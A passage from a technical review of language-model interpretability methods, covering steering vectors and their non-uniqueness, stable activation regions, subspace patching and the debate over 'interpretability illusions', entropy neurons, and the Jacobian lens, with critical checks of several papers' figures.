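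| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The coding vectors behaved roughly like the lower two rows. A linear map can produce the second row if the vectors push later activations in perpendicular directions and we measure only the squared distance the activations move. But the search had trained the coding vectors to produce the same later activations, so in a linear network their effects would add up as in the first row.

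Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found direct evidence for powers slightly above 2 in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards pairs of directions, separately and mixed, and recorded how far they had to rotate before the change at the second-to-last layer passed a threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, the median power was 2.30 for directions that separate pairs of prompts differing in one concept, such as gender, 2.16 for directions from the kind of search that found the original coding vector, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. The result for concepts held in five other models.

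With a power of 2.3, an equal mixture of two concept directions must be about 5% longer than either direction alone to have the same effect. If the same formula holds for 20 directions, their mixture must be about 22% longer. These increases are small, so it makes sense that restoring the averages to full length was enough to bring the code back.

### Stable regions and their boundaries

A response that starts out weak and then grows quickly suggests a boundary. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found such boundaries in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts' activations, A and B, after the first layer at the last token, replaced A with A + α(B − A), and measured how far the final activation moved as α went from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, such as ones ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the final activation barely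 changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, it changed at a nearly constant rate.

The jumps come from training. In randomly initialised models, the output changed almost linearly. The jump became sharper as training went on, and was also sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma. When they started after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, which is about the size of the model with the coding vectors, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

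Inside a flat region, the Jacobian along the path is small, so a direction can look near-null at the starting activation and still have a large effect once a push crosses the region's boundary. This fits the coding vectors well. At norm 7, the substitutes had no visible effect. The average of three, with norm 11.5, gave no code; the average of two, with norm 14, gave mixed results; and single vectors and rescaled averages of norm 20 gave code. The boundary of the coding region seems to lie about 14 units from the starting activation in these directions. In the original vector's direction, it is less than 7 units away.

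This picture doesn't need a shared component, so Bessel's inequality no longer limits the number of vectors. It also changes which Jacobians matter. The difference between steering with w and steering with v is exactly

F(h + w) − F(h + v) = ∫₀¹ J(h + v + t(w − v)) (w − v) dt

where J is evaluated at each point on the straight line between the two steered activations. The vectors have the same effect if these contributions add up to zero, whatever the null space at h. For two perpendicular vectors of norm 20, the line is 28 units long and its midpoint is h plus their average. Since averages of two gave mixed results, the line seems to leave the coding region, or at least to pass close to its edge. The rescaled averages go around instead of through, and stay inside it.

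The evidence for this geometry comes from a small number of sampled answers. Part of it could also be explained by how tokens are chosen, since a gradual change in the logits can abruptly change the most likely token. A boundary also doesn't explain why code, in particular, lies beyond it in so many directions. G-W suggested that the model might redundantly represent a common feature such as coding, or that the long substitutes might be artificial inputs unlike anything the model encounters.

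Later work shows that steering often moves activations across boundaries. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around circles of constant norm and measured how quickly the output changed. Activations from real text lay in basins, regions in which later layers bring nearby activations relatively close together. English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins in Llama 3.1 8B. Two steering vectors that move an activation to different points in the same basin could therefore have similar effects.

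Finlayson and colleagues tested whether this helps with steering from English to Chinese. They kept the direction fixed and chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point in the neighbouring basin where the output changed most slowly. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it was clearly non-Chinese, for 10,000 tokens of general web text. The rest were neutral tokens such as punctuation.

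| How the strength was chosen | Chinese | Non-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, same for all tokens | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned, same for all tokens | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Basin minimum for each token | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Tuning the overall strength produced most of the improvement, and the basins added about three percentage points. That is a real gain for a method with no parameters to tune, but it is still unclear how much of steering the basins explain.

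### A proof that steering vectors are not unique

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses the null-space explanation to make the general claim that behaviour alone cannot identify a steering vector. Its main proposition is that, to first order, infinitely many vectors with different directions have the same effect as any given vector v. In the proof, n is a non-zero vector in the null space of the Jacobian to the logits, so v + βn has the same first-order effect as v for every number β.

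The algebra is correct, but it applies to one prompt at a time. The paper defines two vectors as equivalent if they give the same output on every prompt and at every strength. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so n would have to lie in its null space on every prompt. If the Jacobian is the row (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on another, each null space is one-dimensional, but the only vector in both is zero.

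The proof also requires the Jacobian to have less than full rank. The paper cites Oymak and colleagues as evidence that it does, but their Jacobians are with respect to the weights. In a language model, only the final normalisation is certain to remove directions, and the one or two directions it removes can vary between prompts.

An approximate version of the proposition is much safer. If n's singular value is at most 1% of the largest and v's is half the largest, then adding an n of the same length as v changes the first-order effect by at most 2%. The effects of v and v + n would be hard to tell apart on that prompt, provided both vectors are short enough for the linear approximation to hold.

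### The rank estimates

The paper counts 57 directions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its appendix shows that these counts come from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, although its proof presents them as ranks of the Jacobian. The counts describe where activations vary, so they are not evidence that the Jacobian has low rank on individual inputs. The paper acknowledges that it did not check whether the covariance and the Jacobian have the same null space.

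The paper also makes an arithmetic error in calculating the null shares from these ranks. Each share equals 1 − rank/1000, although the paper gives widths of 4,096 and 2,048.

| Model and depth | Rank | Null share stated | Null share from the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one quarter | 57 | 94.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama, one half | 59 | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama, three quarters | 63 | 93.7% | 98.5% |
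| Qwen, one quarter | 139 | 86.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, one half | 127 | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen, three quarters | 116 | 88.4% | 94.3% |

The corrected shares are higher, but shares this high are almost inevitable with such a small sample. The sample limits the rank to at most 199, so this method would give a null share of at least 95% for any model as wide as Llama and at least 90% for any model as wide as Qwen.

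### Equal trait scores, different logits

In its main experiments, the paper steered both models towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, it computed v as the average difference in activations between the two prompts in 50 contrasting pairs. It then added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and used automatic classifiers to compare the outputs on 100 test prompts. It measured differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

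With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was small, between 0.06 and 0.19. Two sets of 100 independent scores from the same distribution would give an average of about 0.11 by chance. Other tests gave larger values. With 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten averages were between 0.24 and 0.29. In a test with several kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation of the scores, which on its own makes d smaller.

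Small values of d also mean little without a comparison to no steering, because d would be just as small if neither vector had any effect. All of the paper's effect sizes compare one steering vector with another. For example, v and a vector from PCA had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects on Llama's sentiment scores (d = 0.19). PCA does not determine the sign of its components, so the same calculation could have returned the opposite vector. If the PCA vector had a strong effect on sentiment, its opposite would probably push the other way, and the match with v would be luck. The similar effects are easier to explain if neither vector changed sentiment much.

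A separate test shows that adding perpendicular vectors of the same length as v changed the logits considerably. The table shows how far adding v to the unsteered model moved the logits, and how far adding the perpendicular vector as well moved them from there.

| Trait | Qwen: adding v | Qwen: adding the perpendicular vector | Llama: adding v | Llama: adding the perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
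| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

A vector in the null space would barely move the logits, but the perpendicular vectors moved them 54% to 105% as far as steering itself did. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even farther, which the paper still counts as support for equivalence. But a replacement would have a larger effect even if all directions were equally sensitive, because it removes v and adds another vector, for a total displacement √2 times as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector would then have 1/√2, or 0.71, times the effect of a replacement. The ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama, which suggests that Llama is more sensitive to v than to a random direction.

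A steering vector v can change the logits without changing a trait score because the score is a single number. The score's Jacobian with respect to the activation is a single row g, and adding v changes the score by about g·v. Every direction perpendicular to g therefore leaves the score unchanged to first order. In Llama, these directions span 4,095 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, even if the Jacobian of the logits has full rank. A random unit vector typically has a component of only 1/64 along g, so most random vectors will barely affect the score.

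The paper's practical warning therefore still holds, although its evidence for a large null space does not. A vector that makes a model more formal is not necessarily the model's representation of formality, because many other vectors would raise the formality score equally.

### Different vectors for the same behaviour

A stronger test of this warning is to compare each vector with no steering. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a behaviour such as honesty. They computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions, examples and a filled-in answer. On average, all seven types shifted the logits towards the intended answer, and none was clearly better than the rest. Yet the cosines between vectors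 trained on the same questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise cannot explain this range, because repeated vectors from one type of prompt had cosines above 0.99 when computed from at least 200 training samples.

A shared component is a plausible explanation here. If two unit vectors have the same component c along g and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is c². A cosine of 0.07 therefore allows a shared component of 0.26, about 17 times what a random direction would have. The obstacle that Bessel's inequality posed for 800 vectors does not arise for seven.

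Steering can still affect individual questions differently even when the average effects are similar. Steering shifted the logits away from the intended answer for about a third of the samples, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training samples pointed in similar directions.

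The parts that differ between steering vectors can also matter. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how a prompt's activation changed when they added an instruction to express a concept, and used that change as the prompt's axis. They then split a general steering vector into a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it, and gradually shrank the perpendicular part. They tested 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat, and used another language model to judge the outputs.

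In Gemma, leaving in the perpendicular part made the concept appear at lower steering strengths, but it also made the text incoherent sooner. Removing that part completely gave the most stable output. This is probably partly because removing a component shortens the vector at any given strength. The perpendicular part may also contain some of the concept, because the general vector averages over many prompts and one prompt's axis is only a noisy estimate of the concept's direction. Either way, a component perpendicular to a meaningful direction can still affect the output.

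Gao and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would respond to steering. Prompts with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (the correlation was −0.03). The direction of a prompt's own activation change therefore does little to predict how strong the steering must be.

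## What interventions on a subspace can show

Many steering vectors can produce the same behaviour, so researchers who want to find the direction a model itself uses often turn to subspace patching, which copies one component of an activation from one input to another. The patched activation may be one that no input produces, even though the copied component comes from a real input.

### How subspace patching works

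Suppose a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with activations h_A and h_B at some site. Activation patching runs the second prompt but replaces h_B with h_A. If the model then answers "Paris", the site probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Subspace patching copies only the component along a unit vector v, which gives

h_B + (v·Δ)v, where Δ = h_A − h_B

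Patching a single neuron is the special case in which v is a coordinate axis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out. If w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, the first-order effect of the patch is

(w·v)(v·Δ)

The first factor is how strongly later layers respond to v, and the second is how much the two inputs differ along v. A patch works only if both factors are present, so researchers often take a successful patch as evidence that v carries the concept on which the inputs differ. They usually find v by training. The best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to look for a direction along which patching makes the model behave as if the concept had changed.

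### A patch that works through two idle parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the two factors can come from unrelated parts of v. In the toy map y = h₁ + h₃, they would call h₂ disconnected, because it varies but has no effect on y, and h₃ dormant, because it could affect y but is always zero.

If the activations for two inputs differ only in h₂, by 1, they differ by 1/√2 along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2. Patching along v therefore adds (0, ½, ½) and changes y by 0.5. Patching h₂ alone doesn't change y because the next layer ignores h₂, and patching h₃ alone doesn't change y because h₃ is zero for both inputs. Copying the whole activation doesn't change y either.

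If a set of perpendicular directions spans the space, the first-order effects of patching along each one add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying everything. That sum is zero here, so the effects along the other directions must cancel the 0.5, and patching along (0, 1, −1)/√2 moves y by −0.5. One could therefore say that the layer has two channels for h₂ that always cancel, and that the patch moves y because it changes only one of them. A search for the largest effect would find one larger than 0.5, since v = (½, 1/√2, ½) moves y by 0.71.

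### The order of two names

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work on this task had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use it to pick out the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but did not seem to contribute much.

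They trained one direction in the 3,072 hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched along each between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The MLP writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so its output matrix has an exact null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. No direction in the stream is null for every later layer, so for the stream direction they used the null space of the query matrices of three heads that read the signal.

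The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' logits each patch closed and how often the model switched to the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP: gap closed | MLP: switched | Stream: gap closed | Stream: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
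| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, even though that part has no effect on its own. The stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when its null-space part is removed.

An MLP can contain such a direction without playing any role in the task. The name order is already in the stream when the MLP reads it, so the hidden activations also contain it, including in their null-space part. The output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, including the one that later heads read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect these directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with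 an even stronger effect. This is probably their best evidence, because a random MLP has learned nothing about names.

The same pattern held for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along trained directions could change the model's answer from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished without the null-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation had little effect. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-1 matrix to an MLP's output weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction of the hidden activations, and that intervention also failed without its null-space part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores the fact.

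### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, accept the geometry but object to calling the results an illusion. They regard such directions as ordinary features of distributed representations. Activations generally vary within null spaces, and the group sees nothing wrong with a method that detects this variation.

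Wu and colleagues base their main argument on a toy network from the original paper by Makelov and colleagues. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Patching h₃ has the same effect as patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, but Makelov and colleagues treat only h₃ as genuine. When Wu and colleagues removed the null-space part of the h₃ direction, only 20% of its effect remained, so the test for illusions would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

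The 20% depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues patched with what remains of the direction, which is shorter than one, without rescaling it. If we rescale it to length one, as subspace patching requires, h₃ keeps its full effect. (They mistakenly write that rescaling would make matters worse.) But the supposedly illusory direction keeps its full effect too, because the network has one output and both directions become the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, once their null-space parts are removed and they are rescaled. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as h₃. So the test cannot tell the two apart in this network. It does work for y = h₁ + h₃ with inputs that differ only in h₂, where the effect drops to zero.

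Wu and colleagues also doubt the experiments. GPT-2 Small gets 91.6% of the name sentences right, so they consider a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers a null result. But a patch can close half of the logit gap without changing any answer, for instance by lowering the answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, and that three components like this one would be enough to switch the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection makes the MLP direction look less important, but it does not explain why patching one direction closed 47% of the gap when patching the whole activation closed none.

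The criticism applies more strongly to the fact experiments than to the name experiments, which tested directions on new names and sentence templates. In the fact experiments, each direction was learned from a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer.

The two sides agree on what the patch does but not on whether it reveals something the model computes. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two channels that cancel. They think this is unlikely, because the same effect appears with random weights and a great many MLPs would need to have such channels. The MLP direction can shift the answer, but the claim that this MLP normally passes on the name order is much harder to defend, since copying its entire activation from the other sentence did not transfer that order.

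### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so they use its effect as the reference for any trained direction at the same site. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and is below 90°, the most effective single direction has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole, to first order. Just before the unembedding, the median angle between the average change and the average gradient was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3. At 90°, as in the toy map, the whole has no effect but the best direction still does.

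DAS comes close to this limit because its usual loss rewards a larger effect. In fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, directions trained with that loss had a larger effect than the whole representation at this site in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. When the same initial directions were instead trained to match the whole representation's effect, they came within a median of 3% of it. The excess therefore comes mostly from the training objective.

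In the six smallest models, patching the subspace found by DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the subspace patch changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another site. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Freezing the attention weights removed three quarters of their total, so the patches worked largely by changing where the model attends. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare them to what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls pernicious divergences, which open hidden pathways, unlike harmless ones, which later layers ignore.

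The check measures the size of an effect but cannot identify the right direction. The stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the network that outputs 2h₂ + h₃, the genuine and illusory directions both have exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer.

Another precaution is to find subspaces without training them to produce an effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose contents depend on each other as little as possible, and patches them in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. In the toy map, h₃ is zero on real data, so the components along (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2 are always equal. Such a method would keep these two directions in the same subspace.

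### Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a direction because one matrix maps it almost to zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied an early example in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The unembedding of GPT-2 Small turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, but its smallest dozen or so singular values are close to zero. A few neurons in the final layer write almost entirely into the corresponding near-null space. Their weights are unusually large, which suggests that they have some effect, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk them.

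These "entropy neurons" act through the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its size. Suppose the stream has length 10 in directions the unembedding reads, and a neuron adds 10 in a near-null direction. The length becomes 14.1, so normalisation shrinks every logit to 71% of its value. The model keeps the same top choice but is less confident in it. If the top token's logit was 4 above the next, the gap falls to 2.8, and the odds between them fall from 55:1 to 17:1.

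A Jacobian that includes the normalisation can miss this too. When the stream has no component in the near-null direction, a small push in that direction changes the stream's length only to second order, so the derivative is zero. Once the component reaches 10, each further unit lowers all the logits by about 5%.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation's divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of that change for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The researchers found similar entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

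The neurons appear to limit the loss from confident errors by making the model's predictions less confident. When a passage repeats itself, GPT-2 Small predicts the next token with very high confidence, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. Holding that neuron at its earlier average lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong.

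### A small discriminative subspace and a large remainder

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, looked at low-variance directions in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda divided the residual stream at the last token of each prompt into four perpendicular parts:

- P is the component along the unembedding vector of the token the model predicts.
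- D, the discriminative subspace, contains the few directions along which prompts differ most once P is gone.
- S contains the next few directions in order of variance.
- F is everything else, which amounts to thousands of dimensions.

On 224 constrained prompts (16 variants each of 14 questions with one-token answers), the participation ratio of D averaged 4.0 in the ten instruction-tuned models. It did not correlate with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. On open-ended prompts the average was about 14, so the value of 4.0 depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

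Guda describes P, D and S together as a "prediction interface", but only P depends on the unembedding. D and S are perpendicular to P and chosen for their variance. The prediction direction was at an average angle of 84° to 87° to the main axes of variance, so removing it probably changes those axes very little, and D may be close to the ordinary leading principal components. Guda did not test whether a different starting direction would give the same pattern.

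In the main experiments, a fixed random rotation scrambled one subspace about 70% of the way through the network, at every generated token. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models on open-ended prompts.

| Rotated subspace | First token changed | Different kind of response | Incoherent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (12 dimensions) | 64.0% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S (16 dimensions) | 28.2% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
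| Highest-variance directions of F (33 to 51) | 23.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Directions of F that change most between tokens (usually 64) | – | – | 92.3% |

Rotating a subspace moves the activation farther if the activation's component in that subspace is longer, which may explain some of the difference between D and S. The last row is harder to explain away. Whether a direction counts as low-variance depends on which activations we compare. F has low variance across the final tokens of different prompts, but some of its directions vary a lot from one token to the next, and scrambling those directions usually destroyed the text.

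Guda also intervened on the whole of F. Scrambling F at an early layer without changing its length left only 6.1% of outputs unchanged, while halving its length left 38.8% unchanged. Guda concludes that direction matters more than magnitude, but scrambling also moves the activation almost three times as far as halving does. Replacing F with its value from one token earlier changed every output within two tokens. This is less surprising given that F covers nearly all the dimensions of the stream, so the replacement left the model with much of the previous token's state. F also holds most of the average activation, which is the same for every prompt. These tests are strong evidence that a model needs the remainder, but they do not show how much of its importance comes from the small differences between prompts.

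### Telling variance, influence and use apart

In the toy map y = h₁ + h₃, suppose h₁ and h₂ each have variance 1, and we patch between two inputs that differ by 1 in both.

| Direction | Variance | Effect of adding a unit vector | Effect of patching | h₃ after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

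PCA gives the values in the variance column, and the Jacobian gives those in the next column. Patching correctly rules out h₂ and h₃ but fails to rule out the mixed direction. Replacing a component with its average, another common test, has the same weakness because it amounts to patching from the average activation.

The last column reveals the mixed direction, because the patch gives h₃ a value it never takes on real data and that value affects the next layer. An unusual activation is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. In the network that outputs 2h₂ + h₃, patching h₃ also produces a hidden activation that no input would, but the only mismatch is in h₁, which doesn't affect the output.

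In a real model, the best evidence that the model uses a subspace is a patch that stays within the normal range along the directions later layers respond to, at a site where copying the whole activation also changes the output. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small meets neither condition, because copying the whole MLP activation did not produce the intended change in output, and patching the direction pushed the MLP's output well outside its usual range along the direction that the name-reading heads use. Freezing the normalisation or the attention weights can then show which route an effect takes.

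## Reading activations through an averaged Jacobian

Steering and patching change an activation to find out how later layers respond. The Jacobian lens uses the way later layers respond to such changes to put an unaltered activation into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large Anthropic model. Their title refers to a theory of conscious access in humans, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences.

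### From derivatives to a list of words

The lens needs one matrix per layer. For layer 10, say, Gurnee and colleagues run a text through the model and differentiate the final activation at position t′ with respect to the layer-10 activation at position t. Here t′ can be t itself or any later position, because attention carries the effects of a change forward through the text. They average these Jacobians over the pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

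J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped one layer before the end because the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Unlike the matrix that Fernando and Guitchounts computed, this one includes the effects of context and is an average of whole cumulative Jacobians, not a product of single-layer averages.

Backpropagation computes one row of a Jacobian at a time, so a stream with 4,096 coordinates takes 4,096 backward passes per text. The published pseudocode first adds up the final activations at all positions, so that each pass covers every later position. This gives a sum over later positions instead of an average. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the two differ only by a constant factor, and the next step removes that factor.

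To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J̄ and then applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄h))

The highest-ranked tokens are those that h tends to make the model output, now or later, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian from a single text would mix this general tendency with effects specific to how the concept is used in that text.

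J̄ describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation, so J̄h does not estimate the model's final activation. For example, if F(h) = h² and h = 3, the slope times h is 18, but F(h) is 9. The lens is easier to understand as a set of scores. Apart from normalisation, each token's score is the dot product of h with that token's row of W_U J̄. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors, shortened here to "token vectors". A token vector is also the direction in which a small change to h raises the token's score most, on average, so it can serve as a steering vector.

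### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The older logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the activation, which is equivalent to replacing J̄ with the identity matrix. This works if a middle layer stores a concept along the direction that the unembedding reads. Suppose instead that a middle layer stores "red" along h₂, later layers move it to h₁, and the unembedding reads "red" from h₁. For the activation (0, 5), the logit lens gives "red" a score of 0. The Jacobian includes the move from h₂ to h₁, so the Jacobian lens gives "red" a score of 5.

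The tuned lens has a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. It therefore tends to show the answer while the model is still computing an earlier step. One prompt required Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, and the logit lens gave meaningless fragments until about 58%.

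Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. It beat both other lenses even when the Jacobian was averaged over only ten texts. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the activation changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but this is a minor drawback because it is meant to reveal the steps before that prediction.

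An independent comparison found a smaller advantage for the Jacobian lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed answers in the language model Minerva-7B. In layers between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens found them for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21.

### The J-space is not a subspace

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the token vectors can span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all sums of positive multiples of at most k token vectors, where k is usually no more than 25.

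If three token vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the J-space for k = 1 is three rays from the origin. It is not a linear subspace, because the sum of nonzero points on two different rays lies on none of the three. For k = 2, the J-space is the whole plane. In a stream with thousands of dimensions and k = 25, it is a huge collection of cones that point in different directions. Each cone has at most 25 dimensions, but together they span many more, as activations in superposition do.

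Gurnee and colleagues find an activation's J-space component with a greedy algorithm that looks for the k token vectors, with positive weights, that best reproduce the activation. They counted how many vectors they could add before the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the network. At that count, the token vectors explained at most 10% more of the activation's variance than the same number of random directions.

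Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens at any layer in the band. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the top 25 once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens showed as many individual examples.

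### Swapping the two parts of a concept

The J-space component is small but may matter more than its size suggests. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the activation's coordinates along two token vectors. If the coordinates were 3 for "Soccer" and 0.5 for "Rugby", the swap would add 2.5 times the Rugby vector and subtract 2.5 times the Soccer vector. When they swapped these two coordinates, the model named rugby.

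They next built a concept vector without the lens. They took the activation just before the model responds to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 token vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance (its squared length).

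A second experiment swapped a concept that was an unstated step towards the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The J-space part here used 25 token vectors and typically held 10% to 15% of the variance. For the first experiment, the table shows how often the swap put the new item among the model's top five words. For the second, it shows how often the swap ranked the new answer first.

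| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In a 4,096-dimensional stream, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would account for about 6% of a random vector's squared length, though less in a wider stream. The evidence that the J-space part is special therefore comes from the swaps rather than from its small share of the variance. In the naming experiment, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same length, so the 59% and 5% compare the effects of equally long changes. They don't measure how much each part contributes to the effect of the original vector, in which the J-space part is nearly four times shorter than the remainder.

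The naming result also follows partly from the definition of token vectors, which are the directions that make the model say a word. The two-step questions are a better test because "ant" is not the word the model has to produce, and the contrast there is smaller but still clear. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the "spider" vector simply contains some of the vector for "8". The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

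These directions have another advantage over the trained ones that Makelov and colleagues criticised. The lens derives them from general text, so they were not chosen for their effect on the task.

### What the lens does not show

A model can use information that never passes through the J-space. Given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in that language, Sonnet 4.5 named García Márquez. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. Asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width although no number appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the line was, the number did appear, and swapping it changed the model's answer.

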